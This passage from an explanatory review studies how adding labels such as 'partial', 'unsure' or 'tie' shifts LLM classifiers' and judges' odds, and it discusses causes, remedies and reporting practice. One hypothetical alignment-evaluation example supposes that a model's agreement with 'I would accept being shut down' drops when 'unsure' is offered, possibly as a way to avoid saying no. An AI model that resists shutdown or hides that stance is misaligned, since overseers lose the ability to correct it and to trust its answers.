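Buchanan and Foster measured the balance directly, though the third portfolio in their test was worse than the other two instead of lying between them. The twelve models they tested answered with a single letter and no written reasoning.

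No model kept its odds fixed. The table gives each model's score on the IIA index, where 1 means no shift, and the shift that would produce that score if every comparison moved equally. The next column gives the number of nats by which one extra percentage point of expected return moves each model's odds, with the risk term held fixed. Dividing the shift by this figure converts it to percentage points of return. Both conversions are rough because the published scores are averages.

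| Model | IIA score | Equivalent shift, nats | Nats per point of return | Shift in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 0.16 | 0.039 | 4.1 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.824 | 0.36 | 0.098 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | 0.48 | 0.162 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.644 | 0.74 | 0.311 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 1.63 | 0.249 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.322 | 1.65 | 0.632 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 2.73 | 1.482 | 1.8 |
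| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.802 | 0.40 | 1.044 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.586 | 0.88 | 0.488 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.503 | 1.09 | 0.284 | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.498 | 1.10 | 0.393 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 1.73 | 0.381 | 4.5 |

Among the seven open-weight models, listed first in the table, those with low scores mostly react strongly to money. Gemma 4 has the worst score of all, but its shift is worth only about 1.8 points of return, less than half that of Llama 3.1 8B, which has the best score. So a model with strong preferences can shift by many nats and still make the same choice, while a model that barely distinguishes between the portfolios has little preference to shift.

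Sampling noise lowers the OpenAI and Anthropic scores by an unknown amount. (For Gemini, the researchers could read the probabilities.)

Rewording the prompt did not remove the effect. Gemma 4 scored between 0.12 and 0.28 across three versions, and Llama 3.1 8B between 0.84 and 0.92. The researchers also suggest that models with a strong position bias have lower IIA scores. Gemma 4 fits that pattern, but several others don't. Across all twelve models, the correlation between the two measures is only about 0.24.

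Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking of the portfolios is fairly stable and that mainly the strength of its preference changes. This is plausible for most choices, given the size of the shifts. In the seven open-weight models, one portfolio led the other by an average of 4.2 nats when one offered more return and the other less risk. A shift of 1 or 2 nats would not usually reverse that lead. When the researchers picked portfolios that a model should value equally, the average lead was only 1.8 nats, so reversals are much more likely.

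Their other tests only partly support the conclusion. When one portfolio was better on both counts, every model gave it a higher probability, and most models ranked sets of three portfolios consistently when they compared them two at a time. Those tests never add an option to a list, so they can't show that the ranking stays the same when one is added. Counting how often the favourite changed between the two-option and three-option lists would settle the matter, but the IIA index measures only the size of a shift.

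The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen attitude to risk. When they taught it only the preference, its IIA score was 0.59 for a cautious investor and 0.36 for one almost indifferent to risk. Extra training terms, including some that penalised any change in the odds when a bad third portfolio appeared, raised the scores to 0.80 and 0.95. Before this training, the model had scored 0.92, so much of the gain only reversed the drop caused by the first kind of training.

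Stronger preferences made the odds less stable. In another trial with the near-indifferent investor, the researchers made the trained preferences four times as strong, and the score fell from 0.95 to 0.50. If the shift had only grown in proportion, the score would have fallen to about 0.80.

### Ratings of confidence, effort and ability

Many self-assessments use a numerical scale. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models do 38 kinds of task and then give seven self-ratings from 1 to 10. Three ratings covered competence, namely the effort the task took, how well the model understood it and its ability to do it. Three covered feelings or motives, such as how pleasant the task was, and the last was always confidence.

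Ratings of effort and ability generally predicted wrong answers better than ratings of confidence did. On the harder tasks, replacing confidence with the best single rating raised the chance of correctly telling a right answer from a wrong one by an average of 6.7 percentage points in commercial models and 8.9 in open ones. What a model reports about its reliability therefore depends on which question it has to answer, even without a change to the list of possible answers.

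The researchers also replaced the numbers with a scale in words and report that the ratings hardly changed. This is evidence that models don't just react to particular digits, but it doesn't test the effect of a middle answer. A scale from 1 to 10 has no middle option, because its midpoint falls between 5 and 6, and the models had no way to answer "unsure".

An "unsure" option would be ambiguous in a question about confidence. It could mean that the model rates its answer as probably wrong, which belongs at the low end of the scale, or that the model can't estimate its chances of being right, which could be true at any level of accuracy. If "unsure" mainly replaced low ratings, the average of the remaining ratings would rise even if the model rated each of those answers as before.

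Such an option is even more necessary for the ratings of feelings. The researchers deliberately left terms such as self-esteem undefined and take no position on whether the ratings reflect anything inside the model. A model that has to rate how pleasant a task was from 1 to 10 can't answer that the question doesn't apply, so a 5 might mean "moderately pleasant" or might be the nearest available substitute for "neither".

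### Traits, politics and inner experience

None of these experiments gave a model the same personality items or political statements with and without a middle answer and then compared the remaining answers. None did this for confidence ratings or for questions about a model's own experience or alignment either. The World Values Survey example from *Measuring the Machine* comes close, but it removes an answer from the end of the scale.

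The missing comparison matters for questions about alignment. Suppose a model must agree or disagree with the statement "I would accept being shut down", and it agrees 80 percent of the time. When "unsure" is added to the list, it agrees 30 percent of the time, disagrees 20 percent and answers "unsure" 50 percent. An evaluator who looks only at disagreement would find no change, since it is 20 percent on both lists. An evaluator who leaves out the unsure answers would see agreement fall from 80 to 60 percent. The odds of agreeing rather than disagreeing drop from 4:1 to 1.5:1, a shift of −0.98 nats in log-odds, although regularity holds and "agree" is still more common than "disagree".

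If the error is symmetric around one fixed score and the old cut lies between the new ones, the ordered-threshold model would not predict this pattern unless the new cuts lay very unevenly around the old one. Many of the forced agreements may have been weak, or "unsure" may have given the model a more acceptable way to avoid answering no. These explanations have quite different implications for safety, and we can't tell from the percentages alone which is right.

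## Why does an added label move the others, and what removes the effect?

The softmax may seem an obvious culprit, because it makes all the labels share a total probability of one. But it is a version of Luce's formula, so it can't change the odds between two labels by itself. If each label has a score u and the temperature is τ, the formula is:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σ exp(uⱼ / τ)

Dividing one label's probability by another's cancels the sum:

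ln(P(pass) / P(fail)) = (u_pass − u_fail) / τ

Suppose τ is 1, "pass" scores 1.0 and "fail" scores 0.4, so the log-odds of "pass" over "fail" are 0.6 nats. Adding "partial" lowers both probabilities by the same factor, whatever its score, so the log-odds stay at 0.6. If they rose to 0.9, either the gap between the two scores would have grown or the software would have changed τ, as Laya's software does when the number of labels changes.

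Buchanan and Foster make the same argument about language models that answer with a single symbol. The softmax covers the whole vocabulary, so every possible answer has some probability even when it isn't on the list. In their tests, Llama 3.1 70B gave about a quarter of its probability to unlisted answers. Adding an option therefore only changes the prompt, from which the model recomputes all its scores, and adds no new term to the softmax.

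### Five possible causes

Adding a label can change the other labels' scores because the list of options is part of the model's input. Laya, for example, processes the question, all the options and the text as one sequence. A later stage then passes information between the options before scoring each one, so a new option can affect the others at both stages.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
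|---|---|---|
| Joint scoring | Any extra label can shift the odds, and scoring each label separately prevents it | Jev's odds stay fixed when it answers a separate question about each label; how its network produces the shift is only inferred |
| Similarity | The odds move away from the old label that the new one resembles | Tested directly in Jev; true for labels like the rival, not clearly for labels like the gold label |
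| Position | The shift depends on where the new label stands | Tested directly in Jev; position changes the size of some shifts but doesn't explain them all |
| Names outweighing definitions | Hiding the names reduces the shift | Tested directly in Jev on 200 items; hiding them didn't help |
| Reinterpretation of the old labels | Labels that reveal where a boundary lies cause the largest shifts, and exact definitions reduce them | Not tested |

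These causes can operate together. Joint scoring lets one label affect another, and the other four are ways the model might use the information.

Rajput and colleagues infer from Jev's behaviour that it scores labels jointly. Labels with almost no probability still changed the odds between the others, the shift grew with the length of the list, and it persisted when the names were changed. None of this would happen if Jev scored each label separately and then applied a softmax.

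Khan and colleagues found signs in Laya's mistakes that it scores labels jointly. In 22 to 38 percent of its errors on the longest lists, the gold label had beaten each wrong label in a one-on-one comparison. These errors came from the full list rather than from any single competitor, although a change in label order could have caused some of them.

The evidence that Kev-4B scores labels independently is mixed. Rajput and colleagues describe it as doing so, and its odds barely changed when they added a label. But when Gao and colleagues shuffled the labels of ordered scales in two ways, Kev-4B gave the same answer both times for only 58 percent of the items. If it scored each label without the rest of the list as input, the order of the list couldn't affect its answers. The two groups may have run Kev-4B differently, or its scores may be less independent on graded scales than on bank messages.

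### Similarity and position

Similarity alone can't explain Jev's shifts. Adding labels similar to the rival helped the gold label, as expected from similarity, but adding labels similar to the gold label had no clear average effect when they came last. Similarity also explains little of the size of the shifts on CLINC150, where a label from an unrelated field shifted the odds almost as much as one similar to the rival.

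Label order can't fully explain the effect either. The odds shifted even when Rajput and colleagues put the new label last and averaged over both orders of the gold label and the rival. Jev's bias toward the first option was also small on the two main datasets, at −0.04 and 0.06 nats for contested items. However, moving the new label to the front made some shifts larger.

A model can become less sensitive to label order and still have a menu effect, as Laya did. Khan and colleagues gave Laya 12 labels in 24 random orders. For 31 percent of the items, the released version was right under some orders and wrong under others. That share fell to 11 percent in the version they trained further with shuffled options, but each doubling of the list still moved that version's visible log-odds by 0.16 to 0.41 nats.

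A model could ignore order completely and still break IIA. Networks that give each item a bonus for every other item on the list do this.

### Names, definitions and missing text

Careful definitions may not keep an added label from moving the others. Khan and colleagues cite a finding by Azizi and colleagues that, in models like Jev, the probabilities follow the labels' names more than their written definitions.

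When Rajput and colleagues replaced the label names with neutral ones, adding labels similar to the rival shifted the odds by 0.32 nats, compared with 0.29 with the real names. But the description beside each neutral name was only the few words of the original name, so the test doesn't show whether a full definition would reduce the shift.

In Laya, adding a label can also cut off part of the other labels' definitions. By default, the instruction and the options share a limit of 192 tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads. When the options together exceed 176 tokens, the software limits each one to an equal share, which is 29 tokens with six options and 7 with 24.

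Khan and colleagues tested what happens when option text is cut to fit the token budget. They used 24 options with meaningless names and definitions of 28 to 34 tokens, with the informative words at the end. With the default budget, both versions of Laya got 4 to 5 percent right, about the same as guessing. A budget of 768 tokens raised this to 17 percent for the released version and 38 percent for the further-trained one. The software's warning for options that become identical after cutting never appeared. Missing text can't explain the shifts in the IIA tests, because the options there were short enough to fit the default budget.

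### A new meaning for the old labels

Reinterpretation is the most plausible cause when the added label is one like "partial", because the grader can infer from that label that "pass" probably excludes half-right answers. It poorly explains Jev's shifts with unrelated labels, since a news topic gives no information about the boundary between two kinds of bank message. ChatGPT's many reversals when "Pending" replaced "Other" could come from reinterpretation or from a reaction to the word itself.

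A simple experiment could test whether an added label affects the grader through the information it conveys or through its availability as a choice. An evaluator would keep the list as "pass" and "fail" but state in the instructions that another department also uses "partial" for half-right answers. If the odds of "pass" against "fail" shifted as much as they do when "partial" is on the list, the grader would be responding to what the label reveals about the scale. If the odds did not change, the label's availability as a choice would matter more.

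### One yes/no question per label

The most direct way to stop labels from influencing one another is to ask about each one separately. Rajput and colleagues did this with 1,000 items and the same lists of labels as before. They asked Jev one yes/no question per label and chose the label with the highest probability of "yes".

When each label had its own yes/no question, adding a label changed the log ratio between two other labels' "yes" probabilities by less than 0.02 nats, whichever label was added and with up to 128 labels. This result was almost certain, because the other experiment had shown that separate questions in the same call don't affect one another. It shows that Jev's menu effect requires the labels to appear in the same question. But it doesn't show whether joint scoring or reinterpretation causes the effect, because if "partial" isn't in the question, the model can't use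 it to reinterpret "pass".

More surprisingly, the yes/no method lowered accuracy by an average of 8.7 percentage points. With 128 labels, it was right 69.3 percent of the time, compared with 84.9 percent for an ordinary question with a list. Ties don't explain the loss, because labels tied for the top in only 3.9 percent of calls, and counting every tie as correct still left the yes/no method at 78.5 percent overall, against 85.4 percent for the list. Before the experiment, the researchers had decided to call the method a success only if the loss was clearly below 2 points.

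The loss makes sense if showing the model the alternatives helps it choose between them. Suppose a customer writes that a shop refused their card. A model that scores each label separately might give "declined payment" 0.92 and "card not working" 0.93, since both fit. If it were shown both labels together, it could pick the first because it describes the message more exactly. So the dependence on the list that moves the odds may also improve the answers.

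Rajput and colleagues recommend using the list to pick an answer and the yes/no questions to get scores that are comparable between lists. A grader's "yes" probabilities need not add up to one. An answer might get 0.8 for "pass" and 0.7 for "partial", so the operator still needs a rule for turning the scores into a grade. If the rule is to take the highest score, removing "partial" can never turn a pass into a fail, so the method satisfies contraction consistency by design, apart from noise.

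### Averaging over orders and making shortlists

Averaging a model's probabilities over several orders of the same list removes most of the effect of position but not the effect of adding "partial", because every order of the longer list contains that label.

Khan and colleagues found that averaging over ten orders of 12 labels raised Laya's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 points. Averaging over five orders of 24 labels changed it by −0.4 points in one version and 1.3 in the other. None of these changes was clearly different from zero, and running ten orders took ten times as much computation as running one. They also divided each label's probability by its average over all the items, to correct for the model's general bias towards some labels. This changed accuracy by between −1.5 and 0.6 points.

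Another method is to use a shortlist, where the model first answers with the full list and then chooses again from its own top few labels. The gains for Laya ranged from 0 to 2.6 points, and again none was clearly above zero, even though Laya is right 96 to 99 percent of the time when it has only two labels to choose from. Even these figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose the shortlist length that worked best on the test items. One reason for the small gains is that the shortest shortlists omitted the gold label for 1 to 10 percent of the items, so the model couldn't choose it the second time.

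Neither test measured the shift in the odds. A shortlist could make a menu effect harder to control, because different items get different lists. One answer's 0.80 for "pass" might come from a choice between "pass" and "partial" and another's from a choice between "pass" and "fail", so the two figures wouldn't be comparable.

### Training the model to use its scale

Gao and colleagues tried to correct graders' tendency to use too few steps of an ordered scale. They trained two sizes of Kev further on 32,000 examples from eight scales where the problem was severe, then tested both models on new texts. The table uses the same measure of the gap as their test with 2 to 14 levels.

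| Test scales | Kev-0.8B, gap before | After | Kev-4B, gap before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight trained scales, new texts | 52.6 | 13.2 | 53.6 | 14.4 |
| 28 other ordered scales | 25.0 | 29.9 | 26.8 | 21.3 |
| Four sets of unordered labels | 13.4 | Smaller | 3.8 | 4.5 |

On the trained scales, accuracy also rose by 13 to 15 points, so the models weren't just spreading their answers more widely. Training can therefore get these models to use steps they had left unused. On scales they hadn't trained on, the larger model improved a little and the smaller one got worse, so an operator who trains a grader on a pass/partial/fail scale can't assume it will handle a new five-step scale well.

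The experiment measured only how the models used each scale, so it doesn't show whether such training reduces menu effects. Buchanan and Foster's training targets them more directly because it penalised changes in the odds, but it covered only portfolios with a worse third option, not a middle label.

### Taking the mean instead of the top grade

A grader that reports its most likely label can reverse a grade after a very small shift. Suppose the grader gives "fail" a probability of 0.52 and "pass" 0.48. When the operator adds "partial", the probabilities become 0.42 for "fail", 0.12 for "partial" and 0.46 for "pass", so the reported grade changes from "fail" to "pass". If "fail" counts as 0, "partial" as 0.5 and "pass" as 1, the mean grade rises only from 0.48 to 0.52.

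Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared two ways of reading a judge's preference: the mean of its distribution over verdicts and its single most likely verdict. They tested four judges, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, against human preferences on RewardBench and MT-Bench. The mean agreed with people more often than the most likely verdict did in 92 of 120 comparisons.

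Much of the gain came from ties. On a nine-point scale, Llama's most likely score was the same for both answers in 35 percent of the RewardBench pairs, and the mean was still higher for the better answer in 69 percent of those. The mean was less useful when the judge wrote an explanation before scoring, because the explanation concentrated the probability on fewer scores.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much the verdicts changed when the judges scored answers from 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 9. In the table, 0 means no verdict changed and 1 means all of them did. A change of winner counts twice as much as a change to or from a tie.

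| Judge | RewardBench, most likely score | RewardBench, mean | MT-Bench, most likely score | MT-Bench, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, explanation first | 0.103 | 0.066 | 0.128 | 0.105 |
| GPT-4o, score only | 0.150 | 0.080 | 0.214 | 0.136 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, explanation first | 0.213 | 0.149 | 0.223 | 0.131 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, score only | 0.201 | 0.042 | 0.247 | 0.048 |

The mean was more stable in every case. The researchers also give a mathematical reason. If a judge has a continuous hidden score and the scale only rounds it, the median can move by at most half a step, but the most likely grade can land far from the true peak. This happens when the peak is tall but narrow and a broader bump elsewhere on the scale contains more total probability.

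### What happened when the judges could call a tie

Taking the mean doesn't stop the list from changing the judge's preference, however, as another experiment by Wang and colleagues shows. The judges compared the same pairs of answers with two possible verdicts and then with "tie" as a third, a comparison that the other studies of pairwise judges lacked. The researchers averaged each judge's probabilities over both orders of the answers and took the mean. A tie counts as zero in that mean, so the preferred answer is the one with more probability.

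When Llama 3.1 8B gave its verdict without an explanation, its accuracy on MT-Bench dropped from 76.5 to 70.8 percent after "tie" became available, a net loss of about 65 correct preferences out of 1,132 pairs. Exact ties should be rare when the judge's probabilities are averaged, so most of these pairs probably switched to the other answer. With explanations, accuracy fell less, from 80.0 to 78.1 percent.

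GPT-4o's accuracy changed by less than one point, but opposite changes may have cancelled out, since the researchers don't report how many individual preferences changed. Llama 3.1 8B is also a small model from 2024, and it had to answer with symbols such as ">" and "=", which may have confused it. Still, the result is direct evidence that a middle option can change which of two answers a judge prefers.

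### One fine score, cut afterwards

A safer design for ordered grades is to keep the judge's scale fixed and let software assign the labels. For instance, the judge scores every answer from 1 to 99, and the software passes those at 50 or above. If the operator later wants a middle grade, the software can apply new cutoffs of 40 and 70 to the stored scores without running the judge again. An answer that scored 62 then moves from "pass" to "partial", but no answer can move from "pass" to "fail", because the old cutoff lies between the new ones.

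This guarantee follows from the design, so it needs no experiment. But the grades may still be worse than those from a judge that sees the labels, and none of these studies compared the two methods after adding a middle grade.

The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who divided the 99-point scale into nine equal blocks and compared the result with the same judges' scores on a nine-point scale. Turning one distribution into the other would require moving the probability by an average of 6 to 14 percent of the scale's length, or roughly half a step to a full step on the nine-point scale. Replacing direct grades with cut scores is therefore likely to change some grades, even if later changes to the labels cause no reversals.

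The cuts between grades also need careful placement because judges favour round numbers. When GPT-4o wrote an explanation before scoring on MT-Bench, it gave a multiple of five an average probability of 0.036 and each neighbouring number 0.002. Moving a cut from 70 to 71 could therefore change the grade of a large cluster of answers, while moving it from 71 to 74 might change almost none.

The method works only for labels that lie on one scale. If "unsure" means the judge lacks information, it's better to ask about that separately.

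### What a shift does to a threshold

Many operators act on a label only when its probability is high enough. Suppose a company approves a refund automatically when "refund" has a probability of at least 0.75 and otherwise passes the case to a person. In one case, "refund" has a probability of 0.70 and "replacement" has 0.30, so the log-odds of "refund" are 0.85 nats. Rajput and colleagues calculate that lowering the log-odds by 0.3 nats reduces the probability of "refund" to 0.63, while raising them by 0.3 nats increases it to 0.76, which is enough for automatic approval.

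A shift of this size can move any case that starts between 0.69 and 0.80 across the threshold. If 150 cases fall in that range and shifts in both directions are equally likely, about 75 of them would be treated differently, though the company's overall accuracy could stay the same.

Adding a label can push another label's probability below a fixed threshold even if the model obeys IIA. Suppose "refund" has a probability of 0.78 and "replacement" has 0.22, and a new label takes 20 percent of the probability from each. "Refund" drops to 0.62 and falls below the threshold, although its odds against "replacement" haven't changed. Dividing the probability of "refund" by the sum of the two old labels' probabilities gives 0.78 again. This corrects only the proportional loss and leaves any menu effect in place.

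Software settings can cause much larger jumps. The released version of Laya divides its scores by 1.00 when a list has six to ten labels, but by 0.5 when it has 11 or more. Adding an eleventh label doubles every gap in log-odds, even if no score changes. If two labels hold nearly all the probability and the leader has 0.75, the doubling would raise the leader to 0.90. Khan and colleagues found that when this version sorted support tickets using 12 labels, its average confidence was 95 percent but its accuracy was only 74 percent.

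The researchers also tested whether a threshold set on one group of labels works on another. The threshold selects a list of likely labels, called a conformal set, that should contain the correct label at a chosen rate, here 90 percent. They set the threshold on support tickets and applied it to messages to a human resources department, with 12 labels in both cases. The further-trained model's sets contained the correct label only 84 percent of the time. The released model's sets contained it 99 percent of the time but averaged 5.9 labels, too many to be useful. Setting the threshold again with just 60 of the new messages brought the rates to 88 percent for the further-trained model and 92 percent for the released model. The messages changed along with the labels, so the test doesn't measure a menu effect alone, but an operator who reuses an old threshold faces the same problem.

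### How to report and compare results

A pass rate depends on the list of labels the grader could choose from, so a report should give the full label set. This includes labels the grader never used, since even those can shift the odds among the others. The report should also give the labels' definitions and order, the model version, and how the software turned scores into grades. Without these details, the pass rate can't be compared with a later one.

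Comparing rates from before and after a label change requires a bridge, which is a sample of items that the grader has labelled with both lists. The evaluator should also run the old list twice on this sample to see how many grades change by chance. With 300 items and 5 percent reversals, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. If no grade reverses in 300 items, the true rate is probably below 1 percent. The bridge should resemble the items that the operator wants to compare, because a sample of clear cases would hide most of the effect.

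Operators should also choose their thresholds again whenever they add, remove or rename a label. The refund company would run a sample of cases with known outcomes through the new list and find the probability above which automatic approval makes acceptably few mistakes. Rajput and colleagues give the same advice for Jev, and also recommend removing near-duplicate labels and never filling a list with unrelated ones. Where the probabilities matter, they suggest averaging over repeated calls and both label orders, because identical calls to Jev differ by about 0.1 nats.

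If there is no bridge and nobody can rerun the old items, the evaluator should start a new series on the date of the change. Joining the two series would make a change in the labels look like a change in the answers.
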